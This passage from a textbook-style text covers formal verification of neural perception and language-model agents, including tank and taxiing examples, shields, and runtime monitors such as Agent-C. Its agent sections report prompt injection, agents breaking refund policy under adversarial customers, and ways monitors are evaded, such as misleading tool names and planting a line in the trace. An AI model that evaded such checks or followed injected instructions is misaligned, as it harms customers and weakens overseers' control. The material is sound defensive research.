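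Starting only from pictures that the network classifies correctly removes this problem, but the proofs then cover only inputs close to those pictures. Seshia and colleagues also describe a *global* version, in which any two inputs that are close must get similar answers. This is too strict for a classifier that has to give the *same* answer, because only a classifier that never changes its answer can meet the requirement. A series of steps that each change every pixel by at most ε can turn a picture of a pedestrian into one of an empty road. Each picture along the way must get the same answer as the one before it, so the pedestrian and the empty road must get the same answer too.

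A useful classifier has to treat some nearly identical pictures differently. If it must report from camera pictures whether the tank's level is at least 3, it should give different answers for pictures taken at 2.999 and 3.001. It should also give the same answer for some pictures that differ in almost every pixel, such as pictures of the same level taken before and after a cloud covers the sun.

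Seshia and colleagues suggest measuring closeness between scenes instead. Let s describe a scene, with the positions of the cars and pedestrians, and let R(s) be the picture the camera takes of it. *Semantic robustness* then requires:

if s and s′ are similar scenes, then f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) are similar answers

This is closer to what a driver needs, but R has to describe how the camera turns every scene into a picture, so the difficulty is now in E instead of Φ.

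### A sensor bound for the tank

For the whole car, the requirement is much easier to write. Seshia and colleagues give one for emergency braking, which in LTL notation is roughly:

G (moving → distance > Δ)

Here Δ is a minimum safe distance, and the formula has no pixel variables. Their main advice is to specify the whole system this way first and to judge a component by its effect on the system, since some misclassifications matter more than others.

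For the tank, we can calculate exactly what the system needs from its sensor. Suppose the sensor reports x + e, where x is the true level and e is the error, which may change at every tick. The learned controller N then acts on the reading, and the next level is x′ = x + N(x + e):

| Reading x + e | Next level x′ |
|---|---|
| up to 4 | x + 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 − e |
| 6 or more | x − 1 |

If |e| is at most 2, a level between 3 and 7 stays there. In the middle row, 5 − e is between 3 and 7. In the top row, a reading of at most 4 means the true level is at most 6, so it rises to at most 7. In the bottom row, the true level is at least 4, so it falls to no lower than 3.

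The largest bound on the sensor's error that guarantees the tank is safe is 2. A constant error e makes the level settle at 5 − e, because the sensor then reads 5 and the controller does nothing. With e = 2.5, the level settles at 2.5, which is too low.

The contract |e| ≤ 2 is still stricter than necessary at some levels. Between 4 and 6, any reading is safe for the next tick, because the controller never changes the level by more than one unit. Below 4, the reading must be no more than 2 above the true level, and above 6 it must be no more than 2 below it. These conditions exclude only the errors that would take the level out of bounds in the next tick, so no weaker contract on the readings can keep the tank safe.

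The bound also depends on the rest of E. If people can draw up to half a unit per tick, the reading can be at most 1.5 too high.

### The same bound for a camera

Now replace the sensor with a camera that looks at a gauge, and a network C that works out the level from a picture p. The contract becomes:

for every level x from 3 to 7 and every picture p that the camera can take at level x, |C(p) − x| ≤ 2

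A verifier can handle the inequality, but nobody has a formula for the set of pictures, which includes pictures with glare, a dirty lens or condensation on the gauge.

Sometimes no network can satisfy the contract. If a sheet of paper can cover the lens, the camera may take the same white picture at every level. With half a unit of drawing, the reading must be at most 4.5 when the level is 3 and at least 5 when the level is 7. No single reading meets both conditions, so either E must exclude covered lenses or the tank needs a second sensor.

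The tank's proof has always assumed an accurate sensor, even when the sensor was a float gauge, whose accuracy nobody proves. The gauge's maker measures the error at several levels and prints a bound on the packaging. A float's error normally changes gradually with the level, for mechanical reasons, so a few dozen measurements are good evidence about the levels in between. Measurements of a network's error on some pictures are weaker evidence about the rest, because the network may read one picture correctly and misread another that looks the same to a person.

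One option is to train a model of the camera and prove the contract for every picture the model can produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this for airplane taxiing and emergency braking. It compares the model's pictures with held-out real images, so the model's connection to the real camera depends on a sample. The paper also describes the braking problem as still open.

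The other option is to measure the perception errors and derive a bound from them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains this with a *perception contract*, a simple description M that replaces the camera and network in the proof. M is another over-approximation: it has to include every output the real perception module can produce, at least in part of the environment. The system also has to stay safe when M replaces the module. A tool can prove that the system is safe with M, but researchers have built contracts for lane keeping and automated landing from data, so whether M includes all the real outputs depends on how well the data cover the environment.

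*VISION-SLS* (2026) divides the work in the same way. It calibrates a bound on the perception error from data and computes a controller that is guaranteed to be safe if the bound is valid. On a small racing car, the controller kept the car safe in 100% of cases, compared with a reported 93% for an earlier method. The guarantee doesn't show that the bound is valid on a new track.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend contracts wherever a network passes information to ordinary software. The contracts would list assumptions about sensor quality, surroundings and response time, and would let the network answer "unknown". Zheng and colleagues say that the contracts are not guarantees by themselves.

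### An assumption with seven states

A tool can also derive the contract without any data. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental system that steers airplanes along a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates from a picture how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it points. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

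The researchers, who work at NASA, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing, treated the system as four labelled transition systems that run in parallel: camera, network, controller and plane. They modelled only the last two. In the coarsest version, the plane is on the left, in the middle or on the right, and points left, straight ahead or right. This gives nine possible estimates. The model lets the network report any of them at any time, however wrong. An algorithm then finds the sequences of estimates that are safe:

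1. It combines the controller with the plane and marks every violation of the requirement as an error state.
2. It hides all actions except those at the boundary with the network.
3. It merges runs that look the same at this boundary, and counts a merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
4. It removes the error states. For sequences that the controller and plane can never produce, it adds no restriction.

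The result is the *weakest assumption*. It allows every sequence of estimates that keeps the plane safe and forbids the rest. It has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the plane can safely reach, while the controller and plane together have 99.

Suppose the plane starts in the middle, pointing straight ahead, and a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right. The plane is now on the right and points right. Going straight on would take it off the taxiway and another right turn would turn it too far, so the controller has to turn left. It does that for three of the nine estimates:

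- on the right, pointing right
- on the right, pointing straight ahead
- in the middle, pointing right

Only the first estimate is correct, but the other two are harmless. As in the tank example, the contract allows errors that don't affect safety. A tester can also apply the contract to single pictures by checking whether TaxiNet gives one of these three estimates when the plane is on the right and points right.

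The method also works when positions are divided more finely. With 303 possible estimates, the tool took 82 seconds to derive a 301-state assumption from a 92,709-state model.

Păsăreanu and colleagues call it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet and its camera satisfy the assumption. They suggest using the assumption to monitor the network's output while the plane is moving. The monitor can work from the estimates alone because each estimate determines a command and, in the model, each command determines the plane's next position. On a real taxiway, wind or ice could make the plane's position differ from the one the model predicts. They also used TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 pictures to calculate how often the monitor would have to intervene. An intervention becomes almost certain as runs get longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

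### Choices and probabilities

This analysis assumes the worst case for the network. The same assumption about road traffic makes a proof impossible. If other drivers may do anything their cars can physically do, one of them can always swerve into the car under test, and the verifier will report a crash whatever the controller does. If the model forbids swerving, the proof may succeed, but the model excludes something that real drivers sometimes do. Modellers need probabilities to state that swerving is possible but rare.

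A *Markov chain* is a transition system in which every step has a probability, and the probabilities of the steps leaving a state add up to 1. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds a choice of action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. The choice itself has no probability, so it can represent events whose probabilities nobody can estimate, such as when people draw water. In an *interval* MDP, each probability is known only to lie within a range.

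Suppose the tank's camera misreads the gauge in 20 of 1,000 independent test pictures. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 3%. For simplicity, suppose also that a misreading does harm only if someone draws water in the same tick. One such tick makes the level low, and a second in a row takes it below 3. Any other tick returns it to normal.

A model checker searches for the worst combination of choices and probabilities. Here, the worst case is that people draw water at every tick and the camera misreads 3% of the time. The probability of a violation in the first two ticks is then 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, compared with 0.0004 in a Markov chain that uses the single estimate of 2%. With one tick per minute, the worst-case probability of a violation within a day is about 72%.

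A proof over an interval MDP therefore guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most the calculated bound, whatever people do and wherever the true probabilities fall within their ranges. It gives no guarantee if a true probability lies outside its range, or if the next step depends on more than the current state. For example, condensation that stays on the gauge for an hour would make a second misreading far more likely after the first.

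Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, modelled the taxiing system as a Markov chain. For each true state of the plane, they counted how often TaxiNet reported each estimate, and used these frequencies as probabilities. They did this separately for bright and dark pictures, because TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright ones and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the plane was in the middle and pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 964 bright pictures correctly and 44 as showing a plane turned to one side. In the dark pictures, the corresponding counts were 499 and 621.

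They then calculated the worst-case probability that the plane strays too far from the line within 40 steps. At the start, the plane is in the middle and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| both kinds pooled | both kinds pooled | 30.7% |

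The pooled model mixes bright and dark pictures at every step, so its 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

For longer trips, Watson and colleagues adapted Hoare's rules to probabilities. Suppose that each stretch starting with the plane in a state that meets some condition has an error probability of at most ε, and that the condition still holds at the end if no error occurs. Then the probability of an error over k consecutive stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever the order of bright and dark stretches. With ε = 3%, the bound for ten stretches is about 26%.

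*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) also models the perception errors without modeling the images. It represents the errors as continuous-time random processes and proves that an adaptive cruise control stays stable despite them. In both studies, the result depends on how well the error model fits the real perception system.

### What a sample can guarantee

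The simplest statistical guarantee comes from a series of tests with no failures. If a component fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

Three thousand correct readings thus bound the tank camera's failure rate at 0.1%. At one reading per minute, that still allows more than one failure a day. To show a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹, a tester needs about 3 billion trials without a failure. If each trial takes an hour, that is about 340,000 years of testing.

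Engineers can reduce this number by using several pictures for each decision. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) studies a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while they taxi. Its safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The component uses 12 pictures and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the misses are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the probability of failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a miss rate of 0.124 per picture, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

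Testers can check a miss rate of 0.1 fairly easily. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent pictures are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.012, with at most one chance in a thousand of a larger error.

But the 12 pictures come from one video. If glare hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses either all 12 or none, and the component fails with a probability of 0.1, which is 2,000 times the calculated value. Pai acknowledges that the pictures aren't independent. He argues that the independence assumption is only used to set the requirements, and that testers must check them on real sequences. Under the 3/n rule, testing the original limit directly would take 15,000 independent encounters with a sign, without a single miss.

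*Conformal prediction* turns a list of past errors into a bound for the next one. For the tank camera, we measure the error on 99 pictures with known levels and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next picture comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100. It is therefore no larger than the 95th of the 99 measured errors with a probability of at least 95%. If the 95th error is 1.8, the reading satisfies |e| ≤ 2 with at least that probability. This works for any network and any pattern of errors.

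However, the 95% is an average over all levels, so the large errors might all occur below 4, where they matter. Zheng and colleagues mention recent bounds that depend on the state, which may help. A controller also needs many readings. To keep the chance of any bad reading below 5% over a day of 1,440 ticks, the simplest method is to divide the 5% equally among the readings, which allows each a 0.0035% chance of being bad. A conformal bound at that level requires at least 28,799 measured pictures.

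### When the surroundings change

All of these calculations require future inputs to come from the same source as the sample. A *distribution shift* is a change in how often different kinds of input occur, including kinds that were absent before. The 3/n bound is not guaranteed to hold after such a shift. Suppose a tester runs 3 billion trials in daylight without a failure, and later 1% of the inputs are night pictures. The bound for daylight is still 10⁻⁹, but the component might fail on every night picture. The overall bound is therefore about 1%, ten million times higher, and more daylight tests can't bring it below 1%.

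If a share q of future inputs is of a kind missing from the sample, the bound on the failure rate becomes about 3/n + q. To claim a failure rate near 10⁻⁹, one must also show that q is no larger than that. This second claim is also about very rare events, so it needs as much evidence as the first.

Aviation engineers limit the problem by describing in advance the conditions in which a component may operate, called its *operational design domain*. Pai points out that the failure rate can still drift over time, so a bound should come with the period for which the inputs are likely to stay the same. The controller can also cause the inputs to shift. If the calibration pictures come from a tank that stayed near level 5, one bad reading can lead the controller to move the tank to a level that rarely occurs in the sample, where the next reading may be worse.

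In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to calculate how much of a guarantee survives in a new environment. They first record runs of a system in one environment and use them to build an interval MDP, whose ranges contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. A model checker then finds an upper bound β on the probability of a violation that holds for every set of probabilities within the ranges.

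The last step is to record runs in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the probabilities there also lie within the old ranges. The result might be that, with 90% confidence, the system stays safe in the new environment with a probability of at least 99%. If the new environment is very different, the confidence falls. The system may still be safe there, but the old proof probably doesn't apply.

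Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that follows waypoints and on a standard control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the second test, a network estimated the car's position from images. They report that the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. It requires recordings from the new environment, so an airport could use it after a trial period on its own taxiways. It can't assess weather that is missing from both the original and the new recordings.

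## Language-model agents and checks at run time

A language model takes and produces text, so its requirements are at least as hard to write down as a pedestrian detector's. Its transition system is simple to define, but verifiers can prove very little about it. Researchers who want guarantees for *agents* (language models connected to tools such as databases and payment systems) therefore mostly work on the software between the model and its tools.

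### One token at a time

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far, and each step appends one token:

w → w·t, with probability p(t | w)

To get these probabilities, the network computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and applies a function called softmax:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ)

The run ends when the model produces a special end token. In Bollig's definition, each step appends the token with the highest score, so every prompt has exactly one run. If that run never produces the end token, the output is undefined.

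If the program draws tokens at random, the system is a Markov chain. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a nonzero probability of following any text, because e^z is never zero. The model can therefore produce any text, and "the model never writes this sentence" is false whatever the weights are. A provable requirement must bound the probability or restrict which tokens the program may choose.

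With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. The set is finite, so an exhaustive search would eventually end, but a computer that had checked a billion texts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. The search on the tank ended quickly because its run returned to a state it had already visited. A text only gets longer, so no run returns to an earlier state, and two different texts never lead to the same state. A checker could still handle many texts at once if a short formula described the model's response to all of them, but training doesn't produce such a formula.

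### What algorithms can decide about transformers

Almost all current language models are transformers. Their central operation, *attention*, scores every position in the text that is available to a given position. It then converts the scores to weights, usually with softmax, and takes a weighted average of the values at those positions. Theorists often use *hard attention* instead, which gives weight only to positions with the highest score. For the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7, one version puts all the weight on the first 7 and another splits it equally between the two 7s.

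Bollig builds a hard-attention unit that returns the largest number in a sequence of any length, whereas the max networks in the earlier sections took exactly two inputs. A question about a transformer can therefore cover infinitely many input lengths.

The most basic question is whether the network accepts any input. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) explains why other verification tasks depend on it. For example, checking that a network never accepts a text with a forbidden symbol means checking whether any accepted text contains that symbol.

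An algorithm can settle this question for transformers with one kind of hard attention, but *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also intractable. The proof relies on transformers that count to very large numbers, so the paper suggests looking for restricted kinds that can't do this. The paper also describes transformers as "largely out of reach" for the tools that compete at VNN-COMP.

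*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) reports an undecidability result for a very simple kind of transformer, with no positional encoding to mark each token's place and no masking to block attention to later positions. Bollig adds that the general architecture can carry out any computation, and that general positive results about decidability have "yet to be explored".

These results apply to idealised models. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), what a transformer can compute depends critically on its depth, width, precision, positional encoding and input length. As with recurrent networks, undecidability requires something unlimited, so it doesn't apply to texts with a maximum length.

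### The loop around the model

An agent repeats four things: the model produces text, the surrounding software finds a tool call in it, the tool runs, and the result goes back into the text. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give operational semantics for this loop. In a simplified notation, a configuration ⟨p, o, c, r, s⟩ consists of the prompt p, the model's output o, a pending tool call c, a tool result r and the state s of the tools, such as the contents of a shop's database. A dash means that a place is empty. There are five rules:

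```
Infer       ⟨p, –, –, –, s⟩ → ⟨p, o, –, –, s⟩
            if the model's output for p is o

Invoke      ⟨p, o, –, –, s⟩ → ⟨p·c, –, c, –, s⟩
            if o contains the tool call c

Execute     ⟨p, –, c, –, s⟩ → ⟨p, –, –, r, s′⟩
            if running c in tool state s returns r and leaves s′

Feedback    ⟨p, –, –, r, s⟩ → ⟨p·r, –, –, –, s⟩

Terminate   ⟨p, o, –, –, s⟩ → ⟨–, o, –, –, s⟩
            if o contains no tool call
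```

One of Kamath and colleagues' examples is a customer who wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. The rules could apply as follows:

1. *Infer* runs the model on the prompt. All its token steps count as one step here, and the output is a call to the tool get_order_details.
2. *Invoke* extracts the call, records it in the prompt and makes it the pending call.
3. *Execute* runs the tool. This is the only rule that can change the tool state, though looking up an order leaves it as it was.
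4. *Feedback* appends the order details to the prompt, so the model can use them next time.
5. *Infer* runs again, and the output is now a sentence for the customer. *Terminate* makes it the final answer and empties the prompt, after which no rule applies.

The *Infer* rule contains everything that is hard to analyse. For a proof, we can let o be any text. This over-approximates every language model, including one that follows an instruction an attacker has hidden in an email. Any guarantee then has to come from the other rules, which describe ordinary software.

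The rules guarantee very little as they stand, because *Execute* runs whatever call the model writes. In the camera example, nobody checked who the customer was. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, an agent with an existing guardrail made this mistake and told the customer the order details without authenticating her. To prove anything useful, we have to change the rules so that some calls never reach *Execute*.

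### Shielding the tank

A *shield* is a checked component that blocks or replaces another component's actions when they could lead to a violation. Suppose the tank's controller could be anything at all. The sensor is exact, and people draw up to half a unit per tick. The controller proposes a change a between −1 and 1, and the shield accepts it if

3.5 ≤ x + a ≤ 7.

The tank's next level is its current level x plus the controller's change a, minus whatever people draw. The shield permits a only if the next level is certain to be between 3 and 7, and otherwise substitutes the nearest change that meets this condition. A permitted change always exists, even at the ends of the range, where the shield permits changes from 0.5 to 1 at level 3 and from −1 to 0 at level 7. By induction, a tank that starts in this range stays in it forever, whatever the controller proposes.

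The learned controller N never triggers this shield, because x + N(x) is always between 4 and 6. A faulty controller that always drains would end up with a level between 3 and 3.5, which is safe but probably not intended. If the sensor could be off by 0.2, the shield would have to keep the sum of the reading and a between 3.7 and 6.8.

It isn't always enough for a shield to check the next level. Suppose the valve responds one tick late, so that a change a is already on its way when the controller chooses the next one, a′. At level 6.8 with a = 0.5, the level is still within its limits, but if nobody draws water it will be 7.3 in the next tick whatever the controller does. The shield has to keep the tank out of such states, and a simple procedure finds them:

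1. Start with all states that meet the requirement.
2. Remove every state in which each possible command could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

For the slow valve, the first round leaves the states with 3.5 ≤ x + a ≤ 7, and the second removes none of them. The shield therefore permits a′ when 4 ≤ x + a + a′ ≤ 7. The lower limit is 4 because people may draw half a unit in each of two ticks.

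The procedure also shows when no shield can work, because it then removes every level. If people could draw up to 1.5 units per tick and the valve had no delay, each of the first six rounds would raise the lowest remaining level by half a unit, and the seventh would remove all the levels that were left.

Researchers describe this as a game between the controller and its environment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) calls the remaining states the *winning region*, because the controller has a strategy from each of them that always stays safe. The kind of shield defined in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) gives the controller the set of actions that keep it in the winning region whatever the environment does.

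The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complicated controller runs the plant, and a simple, verified one takes over before the plant reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues published a method for computing shields from specifications in 2015. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied shields to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses or correct the chosen action afterward.

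Because the shield works from outside, the learning algorithm "can be chosen freely" (*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, 2026). Shields can also use probabilities. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to cross a grid on which it can slip into lava. The shield computes the risk of every action from a probabilistic model and applies a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. Without a shield, it also earned reasonable rewards but kept ending up in the lava throughout training.

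### No access before authentication

Many rules about agents depend on only a tiny part of the state. The rule "no access before authentication" needs an automaton with two states, "unknown customer" and "known customer", which one bit can store however long the text is. A successful authentication moves the automaton from the first state to the second, and the shield blocks every access call while the automaton is in the first.

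The winning region is also easier to find than the tank's. The tank's water level changes as people draw water, but an agent can stop calling tools, which never breaks a rule of this form. The winning region is therefore every state in which the agent hasn't yet broken the rule.

A single bit that records whether a customer has authenticated can't stop her from requesting a stranger's order. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, therefore compares the data in the calls. It allows get_order_details to run only if the agent has already called find_user_id_by_email, that lookup found a user, and the order exists and belongs to that user. Agent-C gets the order's owner from a read-only function that the tool's developers supply.

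Agent-C replaces the *Infer* rule with a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C reads the relevant parts of the tool state.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks a logic solver whether any continuation of the trace satisfies the rules.
4. If so, the call goes on to *Invoke*. If not, Agent-C discards it and the model generates another.
5. After a set number of failures, an error message takes the place of the call, and the tool doesn't run.

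If the model's weights are available, Agent-C can discard only the rejected call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt when it uses their models.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that this procedure returns. The proof considers each place where the procedure can return a call and assumes nothing about the model. A call passes only if the solver finds a compliant continuation. If the solver runs out of time, the unchecked call doesn't run, though the agent may fail at its task.

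Step 3 checks continuations because of rules such as "close every file you open". An open file doesn't yet violate this rule, since the agent may still close it, but Agent-C can't make the model do so. If the model tries to finish with the file open, a separate *Terminate* rule ends the run in an error state. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) similarly leaves "eventually" rules to be checked when the run is over. Such rules are liveness properties, and a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

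Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each rule as a contract in a version of LTL for finite traces. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and require the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. A violation then shows whether the agent or its surroundings were at fault. They turn each contract into a finite automaton in advance, so checking a call requires no solver. They report, in a paper where two of the three authors work at the company Sponsio Labs, that their checks are orders of magnitude faster per call than the methods they compared them with.

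### Violations prevented and tasks lost

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each group, in which the customer wants something that the company's policy forbids. They also tested two existing guardrails, DynaGuard, which has a second language model judge the agent's calls, and AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules. These are the retail results, in per cent:

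| Model | Guardrail | Ordinary tasks: policy followed | Ordinary tasks: completed within policy | Adversarial tasks: policy followed | Adversarial tasks: harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 66.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
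| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 0 |

Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in most ordinary tasks but in only four of the 17 adversarial ones. In one adversarial task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and the agent tried to comply although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

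Agent-C enforces a formal version of the policy that the score measures, which makes its perfect scores less surprising. The scores show that the enforcement works, but not that the formal rules capture the whole policy. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an *existing* gift card, but the published rule checks only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". Unless something else checks that the card belongs to the customer, a refund to a stranger's gift card would pass.

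Agent-C didn't reduce the number of completed tasks in these tests, probably because a blocked call gives the model another chance to do the task properly. But it doesn't make a weak agent reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 43.5% of the ordinary airline tasks within policy, compared with 42% without Agent-C. In the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%). Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average, 44% longer than without a guardrail.

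*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes another study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's much better results suggest that such a loss isn't inevitable. The survey gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of its nine main claims, and each of those seven rests on only one or two studies. In a household-robot study, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%.

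How the software responds to a violation also affects compliance. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models tasks based on 12 procedures, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings. The first setting had no enforcement. In the second, the software blocked a violating call and warned the model, but let the same call through if the model repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the seven models but did not guarantee it. In the third, the software ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Four models did worst in this setting because they had no chance to recover.

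### Rules that fit every agent

All the rules on τ-bench were specific to one company. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules, such as "no destructive action without an earlier approval". The researchers ran a monitor only on recorded agent runs, taken from the public collections AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge.

The rules flagged 347 of STAC's 483 attacks (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the rules in effect flagged every action of a risky kind. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, because legitimate payments and theft use the same tools. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable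 for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

A monitor also has to react in time to prevent harm. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the rules flagged something before the final harmful call. In 17.7% they flagged only that call, and in 29.9% they flagged nothing.

### What a monitor can't see

A monitor enforces rules about named events, so a misleading name can cause errors. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names. One keyword for approvals was "ack", which also occurs in the names of some Slack tools that approve nothing. Fixing this and a similar error raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. In one run from STAC, which contains only attacks, the agent called confirm_for_deletion and then delete. The monitor counted the first call as an approval and raised no alert.

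Attackers can also write into the trace. Some rules allow a payment or message only if the recipient's details came from an acceptable source. Kekatos and colleagues found that planting one line in the trace defeats a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise flag. They prevented this by tying the details to the specific lookup that produced them.

The guarantee also fails if the monitor's model of the state is wrong. Agent-C's proof assumes that no other process changes the tool state. If a second program reassigns an order between the ownership check and the tool call, the agent may reveal the order to the wrong customer. The shield computation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* counts a state as a win for the shield if the environment has broken the model's assumptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

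Some effects bypass the checks. If an agent has a tool for shell commands, a single call can start a program that deletes files or connects to other computers. A monitor that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish that call from one that lists a folder.

A mistake in the formal rules would be just as serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and an agent scored the same with the translated rules as with the hand-written ones. But Dantas and colleagues report that on a different benchmark, for translation into a planning language, language models got the meaning right in only 25% to 34% of cases.

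None of these rules can check the meaning of free text. A monitor can check that an email goes to an approved address, but not whether it is misleading. *Terminate* delivers the agent's final answer without checking whether it is true, so an agent that never issued a refund can still tell the customer that the money is on its way. Elkoussy and Perez can require every identifier, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool result. This catches invented details, but a promise can be false even when every order number and amount in it is real.

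Xiao and colleagues reply that a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through tool calls, and that the irreversible consequences they want to prevent arise there. This is a good answer for payments and deletions, because the call itself contains the amount and destination or the file to be deleted. It is weaker for shell commands, though engineers can replace a general shell with several narrow tools. A monitor can also block a call that sends an email, but the harm may lie entirely in the wording, in which case the most a rule can do is require a person's approval before the email goes out.

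## Making learned behaviour provable

A shield limits what a learned component can do but does not make the component easier to analyse. If the component had a short description known to be accurate, a verifier could analyse the description instead.

### Three states for the learned tank

The tank's learned controller, N(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − 4) + ReLU(x − 6), has such a description. We can divide the safe levels into three regions and record where each one leads:

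| Region | Next level | Next region |
|---|---|---|
| low: from 3 to just below 4 | from 4 to just below 5 | middle |
| middle: 4 to 6 | 5 | middle |
| high: above 6, up to 7 | above 5, up to 6 | middle |

Pairing each level with its region gives a simulation relation, so a model checker can cover infinitely many levels by examining three states. It can prove that the level stays between 3 and 7. It can also prove that the level is in the middle region from the second state of every run onwards, because no other region has a step back to itself.

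The second result no longer holds in the three-state system if people draw up to half a unit per tick. A level of 3 may then rise only to 3.5, so the system needs a transition from low back to low, which allows a run that stays low forever. The real tank leaves the low region within two ticks, since each tick adds at least half a unit. The level still stays within its limits, but proving that it returns to the middle requires a finer division of the levels or a decreasing quantity like Floyd's.

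Each row of the table is a claim about every level in a region. Suppose an engineer fills in the table by trying the levels 3, 3.5, 4 and so on up to 7. All nine lead to the middle region. They also do so with this network:

N′(x) = N(x) − 10·ReLU(x − 3.05) + 20·ReLU(x − 3.25) − 10·ReLU(x − 3.45)

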